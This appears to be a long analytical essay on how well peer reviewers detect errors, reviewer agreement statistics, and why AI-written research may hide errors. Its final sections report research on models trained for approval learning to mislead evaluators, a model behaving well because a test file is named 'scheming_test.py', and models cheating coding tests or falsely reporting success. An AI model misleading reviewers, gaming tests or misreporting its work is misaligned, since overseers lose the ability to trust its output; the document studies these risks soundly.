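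A later review, Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covers ten trials up to April 2022 and concludes that training may have little or no effect. It reports a slight gain in error detection, from 2.7 to 3.25 errors out of nine. That gain comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, and the numbers match the third paper of the *BMJ* trial, so it is probably not independent support.

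The ten trials tested only short courses, such as a one-day workshop, so longer training might still teach people to review. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But an afternoon of instruction is unlikely to turn non-experts into competent checkers, and the people trained may not notice that it hasn't worked. In the *BMJ* trial, 81% of those who gave feedback on the workshop expected their reviews to improve.

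### Why 30% is a benchmark and not a ceiling

In most research, non-experts probably find fewer errors than qualified reviewers, who find about three in nine. The trials do not establish this, however, because they measured what reviewers wrote down under ordinary conditions. Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, or could find more with more effort.

Reviewers often stop once they have found enough errors to judge a paper. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, tell reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to describe it, mention that the rest of the paper is unreviewed, and stop there. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was an unwitting subject in a *BMJ* experiment, apparently the one by Godlee and colleagues. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal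 flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked her to. By her account, the experiment scored her as though she had tried to list every flaw, which she had seen no reason to do.

Greenhalgh's objection is a good one, but early stopping cannot explain most of the missing errors. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. If reviewers were mainly stopping early, those who recommended rejection should have listed the fewest errors, because only they had a reason to stop. Reviewers who ask for revisions have every reason to list the faults that need revising, so their 30% is probably close to what they noticed.

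Most of the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, although another common defence is that they were not on their guard. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and some reviewers worked out that the papers had been tampered with and looked harder as a result. Godlee and colleagues did not tell one of their five groups about the study, and found no significant differences between the groups. Knowing about a study is still different from knowing that a paper contains nine major errors, because a reviewer who knew the number would presumably keep looking after finding three.

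The *BMJ* figures may also overstate how many errors the average reviewer finds. Just under half of the reviewers considered for the trial took part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

A non-expert might have an advantage in effort. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid for the trial and had three weeks to fit each paper around their jobs. An official whose department is about to spend millions based on a report can give it a week, telephone the author and ask for the spreadsheet. Such an official could well find more than 30% of the errors that persistence can uncover. The trials are best read as showing what a qualified person finds with ordinary effort and only the paper. A claim that a non-expert catches most errors under the same conditions would need evidence.

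### Which kind of expertise

"Qualified" can mean that a reviewer knows the subject, knows research methods, or is senior. Subject knowledge mattered less than usual in the *BMJ* trial because Schroter and colleagues chose papers about medical records and communication, so that doctors from any specialty could follow them. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, although some reviewers may not have known much about randomised trials.

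Seniority does not seem to help. In another of the Peer Review Congress abstracts, van Rooyen and colleagues compared reviewers' backgrounds with the quality of their reviews, as rated by editors and authors, in 286 pairs of reviews. Holding a PhD, having a higher academic post and reviewing more papers a year made no detectable difference. Reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Older reviewers scored lower, with a drop of a full standard deviation between ages 30 and 50. These are correlations, and people who choose to study statistics may already be more careful readers.

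In a survey reported at the same congress, editors of clinical journals said they gave more weight to subject expertise than to expertise in research methods when choosing reviewers. This is a reasonable way to find someone who can tell whether a paper is new or important, but it is less clear that such a reviewer will notice a biased randomisation.

Junior doctors are an intermediate case, because they know the medicine but often not the statistics. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) recruited 78 neurology residents, qualified doctors training in the specialty. At the start, the residents rated their confidence in telling whether a study had used the correct statistical procedure at 1.96 out of 5. Each resident was to review five papers, each with ten planted errors. Half the residents had a faculty mentor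 to discuss each review with.

The mentored residents rated their understanding of research methods higher than the other residents rated theirs, by 3.69 to 2.61 on a five-point scale. But their reviews were no better, and neither were their scores on a test of statistics and epidemiology, which fell in both groups, from an average of 66% to 55%. Wong and colleagues did not report how many of the planted errors the residents found. The trial suggests that guided practice can make reviewers more confident without making them better at reviewing, which is a risk when they approve other people's work. However, the trial was small, and many residents skipped reviews or meetings with their mentors.

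### Students and academics reading the same abstract

Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*. They asked 687 academics and 113 psychology students to rate the quality of an abstract about test anxiety on a seven-point scale. They varied the abstract's reported sample size (54 or 540), whether its main result was statistically significant, and whether one of its statistics contained an error.

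The error was in a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. The abstract gave a test statistic of about 2.3 or 2.4, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about .01, but the faulty versions gave the p-value as below .001. A reader who remembers that a p-value below .001 requires a test statistic above 3 can see the mistake immediately. Other readers would need a reason to check the p-value and a calculator to do so.

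The error had no effect on the ratings. Academics gave the article abstract an average of 3.53 with the error and 3.57 without it. Participants had to name the three aspects that mattered most to their rating, and three of the 393 who read a version with the error mentioned it.

The 0.8% is not comparable with the 30% from the medical trials, because nobody had asked the participants to look for errors. Some may also have noticed this one and reasonably considered it unimportant. A p-value of .01 still counts as statistically significant by the usual standard, so the mistake did not invalidate anything. The result is better evidence of what people notice when asked whether a piece of work is good, which is roughly the position of a manager who receives a report for approval.

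More experienced reviewers were stricter but not noticeably more observant. Among those who believed the abstract came from a master's thesis, students rated it 4.42 and academics 3.96. The two groups largely agreed on which characteristics of a manuscript matter. Only three people named the error, so the study cannot show whether academics are better at spotting errors, and the student sample was too small for firm conclusions. The only feature that affected the ratings was the number of participants. Increasing it from 54 to 540 raised the average rating by a quarter of a point, and noticing that difference takes no expertise.

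### Where general judgement is enough

Laypeople can do better than chance at some judgements about research. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a PhD in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 studies that other researchers had already repeated, with mixed success. The participants correctly predicted whether a study had been replicated successfully 59% of the time. Accuracy was 67% when the description also included a measure of how strong the original evidence was and explained what it meant.

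This is a real skill and would help in review. Suppose that wrong predictions fell evenly on good and bad studies, so that 67% accuracy meant a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 33%. If 20% of studies were bad to begin with, about 11% of those approved would be bad, or about 15% at 59% accuracy. But the reviewer would also reject a third or more of the good studies. A failed replication also does not always mean the study had an invalidating error, because a careful study can produce a false result by chance.

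The participants could do this because the studies were about how people behave, which everyone has some experience of. Laypeople as well as psychologists can recognise a surprising claim about human behaviour, but few people have comparable intuitions about how a protein folds.

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that general ability helps little with difficult questions outside people's own fields. For *GPQA*, specialists wrote hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. AI models have long since outscored both groups, so the test is now more useful as evidence about human expertise.

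With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The gap is partly deliberate, because the writers tried to write questions that outsiders could not answer by searching. Choosing an answer is also a different task from finding a mistake in a paper. But a typical manager approving a technical report is in a weaker position than these outsiders, who were clever, motivated and used to research, and had far more time per question than a reviewer has per sentence.

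Reviewers therefore miss errors for two different reasons. One is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. This must be true of many of the emergency doctors who failed to notice that a paper's conclusions did not follow from its results, and of some of the *BMJ* reviewers who missed a biased randomisation. More time, a narrower question or a warning that something is wrong could plausibly help, and a patient non-expert could catch some of the same errors.

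In other cases the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot the error, and rereading helps little. A non-expert could have reread the AI's faulty corollary in complexity theory many times without seeing the problem. No trial has yet planted both errors that take patience to find and errors that take expertise in the same papers, then given them to specialists and non-experts, which would be the obvious way to measure the difference.

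The table lists the available figures. Only the first three rows give detection rates in the usual sense, and no participants in any of the studies were judging AI-written research.

| Task | Reviewers | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a paper with 10 major errors (Baxt and colleagues) | 203 journal reviewers | Invented drug trial | About 34% of errors found |
| Review a paper with 8 weaknesses (Godlee and colleagues) | 221 journal reviewers | Altered medical paper | About 25% found |
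| Review papers with 9 major errors each (Schroter and colleagues) | 607 journal reviewers | Three altered medical trials | 29% to 33% found |
| Rate an abstract, with no request to find errors (Augusteijn and colleagues) | 393 academics and students who saw the error | Invented psychology abstract | 0.8% named the error |
| Predict whether a study will replicate (Hoogeveen and colleagues) | 233 laypeople | Plain descriptions of real studies | 59% correct, or 67% with the strength of evidence |
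| Answer specialist science questions (Rein and colleagues) | Specialists and skilled outsiders | Multiple-choice questions | 65% correct for specialists, 34% for outsiders |

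## What agreement between reviewers does and does not show

Researchers who plant errors in a paper can count how many each reviewer finds. Journals and funding agencies rarely have a list of the errors in the work they review, so they often measure how much reviewers of the same work agree, which is called *inter-rater reliability*. In the studies below, human reviewers, most of them experts, assessed papers or proposals written by humans.

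### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Suppose two reviewers score six papers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means "accept". The scores here are invented.

| Paper | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | Both accept |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 | Both accept |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | Split |
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 | Split |
| E | 4 | 2 | 3 | Both reject |
| F | 2 | 4 | 3 | Both reject |

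*Cohen's kappa* uses only the verdicts. The reviewers agree on four of the six papers, or 67%. But each accepts half the papers, so they would agree half the time even if they tossed coins. Kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement they cover:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.667 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.33

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) uses the scores themselves. It is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the papers:

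ICC = variance between papers ÷ (variance between papers + variance within papers)

With two reviewers, the variance within a paper is half the squared difference between its two scores. This averages 4 across the six papers. The papers' average scores have a variance of 3.6, but part of that is noise from having only two reviewers per paper. Subtracting the noise (4 ÷ 2 = 2) leaves 1.6 for real differences between papers. The ICC is therefore 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 4), or 0.29. The other 71% of the variation comes from who reviewed each paper and from chance.

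### How many reviewers a reliable average needs

An average of several scores is more reliable than one score, because some of the noise cancels out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviewers:

Reliability of the average = *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found an intraclass correlation of 0.26 in 23,414 reviews of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. At that level of agreement, the average rating from nine reviewers has a reliability of 9 × 0.26 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.26), or 0.76. Eight reviewers fall just short of 0.75, which many researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability.

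| Reviewers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The formula assumes that reviewers score independently, and it treats everything their scores have in common as signal. If all nine reviewers overrate well-written proposals, their average score will be highly reliable by this measure but still too high for those proposals.

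### Journals and conferences

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of journal review that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. Even these figures may be too high. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, perhaps because small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement. The ICC was 0.23 in an analysis that gave larger studies more weight.

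Most journals ask reviewers to judge a paper's importance, which is partly a matter of taste, as well as its soundness. *PLOS ONE* asks them to judge scientific validity alone. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted there. In the first round, the ICC and kappa were both 0.19, so reviewers agreed no more than at ordinary journals even though they were not asked to judge importance.

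This suggests that even experts may not agree about errors, but it is not conclusive. Some reviewers may have ignored the instruction. Reviewers also had to choose between acceptance, minor revision, major revision and rejection, so two people who noticed the same fault could still disagree about how much work it would take to fix. To protect reviewers' privacy, the team flipped 3% of the decisions at random, which lowers agreement slightly.

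Teplitskiy and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from different schools of thought. Reviewers who had written a paper with one of the authors had a predicted 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for those with only remote connections. Favouritism could explain some of that difference, but co-authors of an author's co-authors were also more lenient than more distantly connected reviewers, and they had little to gain from it. Closely connected scientists may share views about which methods are sound.

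Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a more direct test in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* In 2021 they ran the review process for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different verdicts on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have differed on 35%, so kappa was about 0.34. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count as agreements. Without them, kappa is about 0.31.

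The 23% figure makes the process look more consistent than it was, because most of the agreement was about papers that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave almost the same result. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) recall that the 2014 result surprised some researchers, although predictions made beforehand were roughly right.

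After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers with split verdicts. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own decision, and in just 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some verdicts split because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

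Even unanimous decisions were unreliable. On 24 papers, everyone on one committee agreed to accept and everyone on the other agreed to reject. An author or editor who saw only one set of reviews would have thought the case was clear.

### Grant agencies

Grant reviewers judge plans rather than finished results, so their disagreements are less directly about errors. But researchers have measured these disagreements on a larger scale.

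For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a partial explanation from Molly Carnes, one of the researchers. She said that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores. If so, two reviewers can give very different scores even when they have noticed the same problems.

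In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews of each. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching even 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

An Australian experiment found much more agreement. Two independent panels at the National Health and Medical Research Council each reviewed the same 60 applications for early-career funding, without knowing which ones were duplicates. The panels made the same decision on 83% of the applications, funding 23% and rejecting 60%. The published agreement figure, adjusted for chance, is 0.75, although Cohen's kappa calculated from those percentages is closer to 0.6. Both figures are high for peer review, but they are imprecise because there were only 60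 applications.

The type of grant may have raised agreement. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they can count publications and past grants. A scheme that funds people's careers probably relies more on such records than one that funds projects. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) estimated how random variation in panel members' scores would change decisions on project grants from the same Australian council. Of 620 funded grants, 59% would sometimes have been rejected.

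In the largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and kept 89,284 for the main analysis. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. The table shows how far, on average, a review's score was from the mean score for its application, and how reliable the scores were.

| Funder | Average distance from the mean | ICC, one reviewer | Reliability of the average score | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
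|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 or 15 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Norwegian Research Council | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |

The funders actually used between three and five reviewers per application on average, so reaching 0.75 would mean roughly doubling or tripling the number.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that correcting every score for its reviewer's general harshness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. This fits poorly with Carnes's explanation, at least if reviewers who convert weaknesses into low scores do so consistently. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, and training everyone to use the scale in the same way would do little to reduce it.

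### When all the work is similar in quality

In the Norwegian table, Dam had the lowest ICC even though its reviewers' scores were the closest together. Kavli's reviewers were almost twice as far apart, but its ICC was higher. This is because the ICC compares disagreement between reviewers with how much the applications vary in quality. Dam's scores varied little from one application to the next, so even small disagreements were large by comparison.

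This effect can be strong. If an editor discards E and F, the two weakest of the six invented papers, the ICC falls from 0.29 to below zero, even though the scores for the other four haven't changed.

A serious objection to the result of Pier and colleagues is that NIH had eventually funded all 25 of the applications they used. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) calculated the ICC for 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two-thirds or so, the estimate fell to zero. They conclude that a zero from a narrow group of good applications does not mean that peer review as a whole is arbitrary. The same caution applies to the estimate of Forscher and colleagues, because all the proposals they used had also eventually won funding, some after revision.

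The objection is right about peer review as a whole, but it is less reassuring to someone choosing among good applications. Reviewers can apparently identify weak work but not rank the rest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed over 80% of the time on whether a poor application deserved funding, but only about a third of the time on a top-scoring one. Erosheva and colleagues point out that reviewers might make finer distinctions if asked to, since NIH tells them to score each application against the full range.

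Work with a subtle error is probably like the good applications in this respect, because it looks sound. Reviewers' ability to agree about obviously weak work therefore does little to help them catch the error.

### What low agreement says about accuracy

*Reliability* is how consistently reviewers score the same work, and *validity* is whether their scores measure what they are supposed to. Low reliability limits validity, because if two reviewers from the same pool often disagree about whether a report is sound, at least one of them is often wrong.

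The level of agreement between reviewers limits how high their detection rate can be. Suppose that 20% of reports are invalid, and that reviewers are chosen at random from a large pool and reject 20% of reports on average. The gap between their detection rate and their false alarm rate can then be no larger than the square root of kappa. If kappa is 0.19, as at *PLOS ONE*, the gap is at most 0.44. At best, the average reviewer catches about 55% of invalid reports and wrongly rejects about 11% of valid ones.

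Reviewers could do that well only if they agreed solely because they recognise invalid work. If they agreed only because they dislike the same style of writing, and that style is unrelated to validity, kappa would still be 0.19. But they would reject 20% of the invalid reports and 20% of the valid ones, so their reviews would not help identify invalid work.

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, make a similar calculation for grants. About 18% of the NIH applications that Erosheva and colleagues studied won funding, and Bartoš and Martinková estimate that about 40% of those winners were not among the true best 18%. This estimate is a minimum because it assumes that reviewers' only fault is random noise. However, most of the mistakes would be close to the cut-off.

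Scores can be useful even when their ICC is low. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, studied around 100,000 biomedical papers that experts had recommended after publication. The experts agreed poorly about how good the papers were, but higher-rated papers were more likely to be highly cited. Citations are a partial indication of a paper's influence and a much weaker indication of whether it is correct.

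### Why high agreement can mislead

Reviewers who share a mistake will agree about it, which is a particular danger when they talk to each other before giving a final score. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that in the NIH experiment, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels, but it was −0.05 between different panels that had discussed the same applications.

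Each panel had reached agreement, but the panels' views had nothing in common. A member of one panel would probably have felt that the discussion had worked, and the funder would have had no reason to doubt it. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) cites other studies in which discussion brought reviewers closer together without making the final score more reliable.

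Reviewers can also agree because they use the same simple rule of thumb. Forscher and colleagues note that counting an applicant's publications is reliable, because everyone gets roughly the same number, but may be a poor measure of the proposal. Similarly, two managers who approve every report with a clear summary and professional charts will agree almost perfectly, even if they miss every invalid calculation.

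It is therefore a mistake to judge reviewers' competence by how well they agree. Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was about 15% greater among specialists than among general panel members, who more often score applications outside their own field. They had expected the specialists to agree more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found slightly larger differences between the scores of pairs of reviewers with more expertise.

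These results don't show that generalists are more accurate. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists may notice more of the issues that informed people disagree about, and that funders may send them the most complex applications. Generalists may also agree because they rely on the same few obvious features. We can't tell from the Norwegian data which explanation is right, because nobody knows which scores were correct. But if an organisation replaced its specialists with non-experts, its reviewers could agree more often even though its decisions got worse.

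### Disagreement between people who know different things

Editors often deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, and such reviewers ought to disagree. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, of which ten have a fatal statistical error and another ten have a fatal laboratory error. It sends each paper to a statistician and a biologist. The statistician rejects the ten with statistical errors, the biologist rejects the ten with laboratory errors, and each accepts the rest.

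The two reviewers agree on 80 papers, slightly fewer than the 82 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.11. Yet an editor who rejects every paper in which either reviewer finds a fatal error will reject all 20 invalid papers and no valid ones. If the editor instead rejects only papers that both reviewers object to, all 20 invalid papers will be published. The ceiling calculated above does not apply here because the editor chose the reviewers for their different knowledge rather than drawing them at random from one pool.

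Real reviewers are never this tidy, and much of their disagreement is surely noise. But an average score hides disagreement altogether. A paper with scores of 5 and 5 has the same average as one with scores of 8 and 2, and in the second case the low score may come from the only person who checked the proof. Hill, in *peer review agreement*, draws on Lee's argument that reviewers' differences can be legitimate. Hill argues that turning reviews into numbers early and averaging them discards the reasons behind them, and would give reviewers room to discuss their differences first. Given what happened on the NIH panels, it seems wise to have them write down their objections before they talk.

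Objections are also easier to check than scores. If one reviewer says a proof fails at a certain step, an editor can ask a third person to look at that step. An objection raised by only one reviewer may be a false alarm or an error that everyone else missed, and the editor can't tell which by counting how many reviewers noticed it.

In its experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the paper had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Because of such flaws, it rejected four papers that one committee had wanted to accept, including one that the committee had picked out for special attention. The committees disagreed about whether the flaws in two other papers were fatal. They jointly set conditions for the authors, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers.

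## Why errors in AI-written work can be harder to see

The reviewers in the planted-error trials and the agreement studies read human-written work. An AI system may make different mistakes from a person, or present the same mistakes more convincingly. If so, reviewers who find about a third of the major errors in a human-written medical paper may find fewer in an AI-written one.

How much invalid work gets past a reviewer depends on how many errors the author makes and how likely the reviewer is to miss each one. A better AI system may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot. Most arguments that AI errors are hard to see concern only the chance of missing each one.

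### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Raters give lower ratings to answers with errors they notice, so training discourages errors of that kind but not the ones raters miss.

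Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. Raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, so they miss 44 in total. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 12 obvious and 32 subtle errors remain. The same raters would now catch only 36% of the model's errors, down from 56%. But they would miss 28 errors instead of 44, because the model makes fewer errors overall.

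This kind of filtering therefore lowers a reviewer's detection rate without making the approved work any worse. Approval training lets more errors through only if it also makes wrong answers more convincing. That could happen because answers that look right get higher ratings, so a model that can't find the right answer can still raise its score by making a wrong one look better.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens, using two small models that are now very old. One model answered two-choice questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic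 engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after approval training. For the reading task, the team trained one version of the model on predicted ratings of answers to such questions and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest available tests. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

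| Before → after approval training | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Detection rate for wrong answers | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The detection rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure the chance of missing an error, regardless of how many errors the model made. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since there were only two possible answers.

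The evaluators were still careful after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

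The readers knew enough to judge the answers but didn't have enough time, since a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read. They were therefore more like busy managers reviewing a long report than laypeople checking a proof.

### Faults in the experiment, and later tests

The experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code and found that the models predicting the ratings in the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given such a short extract that it lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable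 code.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the reading task with general preferences. They used a newer model, supplied the full passages and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little.

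They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining errors harder to spot. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training. This seems right, because although the evaluators did approve more wrong answers, the models that gave them had little chance of learning to give correct ones.

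Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers often cannot check everything, although their paper had not mentioned the limit. This defence is partly convincing for research, because a model working on a problem beyond its ability, for raters who cannot check the answer, is in a similar position to one that has seen only a fraction of the passage. In another of the team's tests, a model trained on correctness misled evaluators far less often. Training a model to win raters' approval therefore seems most dangerous on questions that neither the model nor the raters can answer.

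Later tests have produced mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), approval training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). This is evidence that training can make language both more misleading and more popular, but the test counted misleading phrases, not errors that people failed to notice.

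*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found something closer to the opposite, with invented claims becoming easier to identify as false as training went on. The team trained models to persuade, using cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and collected claims that the models had invented at three points in training. However, the judges were versions of the models themselves, and people might have reacted differently. Later versions were also worse at recognising the same inventions, which suggests that relying on a system to check its own work may be risky.

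### When good writing stops being a clue

Readers who cannot check an argument often judge from the writing how much care went into it. This used to be reasonable. Suppose that 20% of papers are invalid, and that 80% of valid papers but only 40% of invalid ones are well written. A well-written paper then has an 11% chance of being invalid. If AI makes 95% of both kinds well written, that chance rises to 20%, the same as for all papers, so good writing is no longer evidence that a paper is valid.

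In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in papers from three large preprint archives. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to go on to be published, but among papers that appeared to have been written with AI help, those with more complex language were slightly less likely to be published.

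The result fits the argument, but publication is a poor measure of correctness, and complex language is not necessarily clear or careful. The comparison also depends on software estimates of which authors used AI. Some of the change may be welcome, because Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI lowered barriers for researchers who are not native English speakers. Reviewers may previously have undervalued sound work because its English was awkward.

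The reversal is also mildly reassuring about expert reviewers, because it suggests that fluent prose alone did not persuade them. They could presumably see other weaknesses. Losing the clue matters more to a reader who has little else to judge by, such as an official reading a forecast outside their field.

### Mistakes people do not expect

Reviewers tend to look for errors where people usually make them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this habit may fail with AI-written research, because AI systems will make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones. Their main concern is AI safety research. In one of their examples, an AI doing research writes a test for whether a model has hidden, harmful goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might see the name and behave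 well just for the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check it.

They give other reasons to expect hidden errors, including that AI is trained on human approval and that its arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. They also worry about errors that many papers share, especially when someone combines those papers into a single safety judgement.

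None of this measures how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples and with figures on how often models misbehave. On coding tasks with no honest solution, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers have since replaced both models, and these rates don't measure whether a reviewer would notice the misconduct. The team also says that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. It proposes an experiment in which one group uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another group tries to find them with AI help. This would begin to provide the missing evidence.

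An unfamiliar mistake can also be obvious. The AI-written paper that reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1 contained an error that few people would make, but anyone who knew the scale could see it. Unfamiliar mistakes may also be a bigger problem for experts than for non-experts, because experts know more about where human authors usually slip, and that knowledge becomes less useful when the author is an AI.

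### What happened when mathematicians checked AI proofs

Research mathematics provides some of the best evidence about convincing AI errors, because specialists can usually settle whether a proof is correct. For *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues took ten problems from their own unpublished research and kept their solutions encrypted while others tried to solve the problems with AI.

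Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when the team tried the ten problems on the public models of February 2026, the models produced confident proofs for all of them, but only two were correct. A reader who relied on that confidence would have accepted the eight wrong proofs as well. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of the two problems solved correctly.

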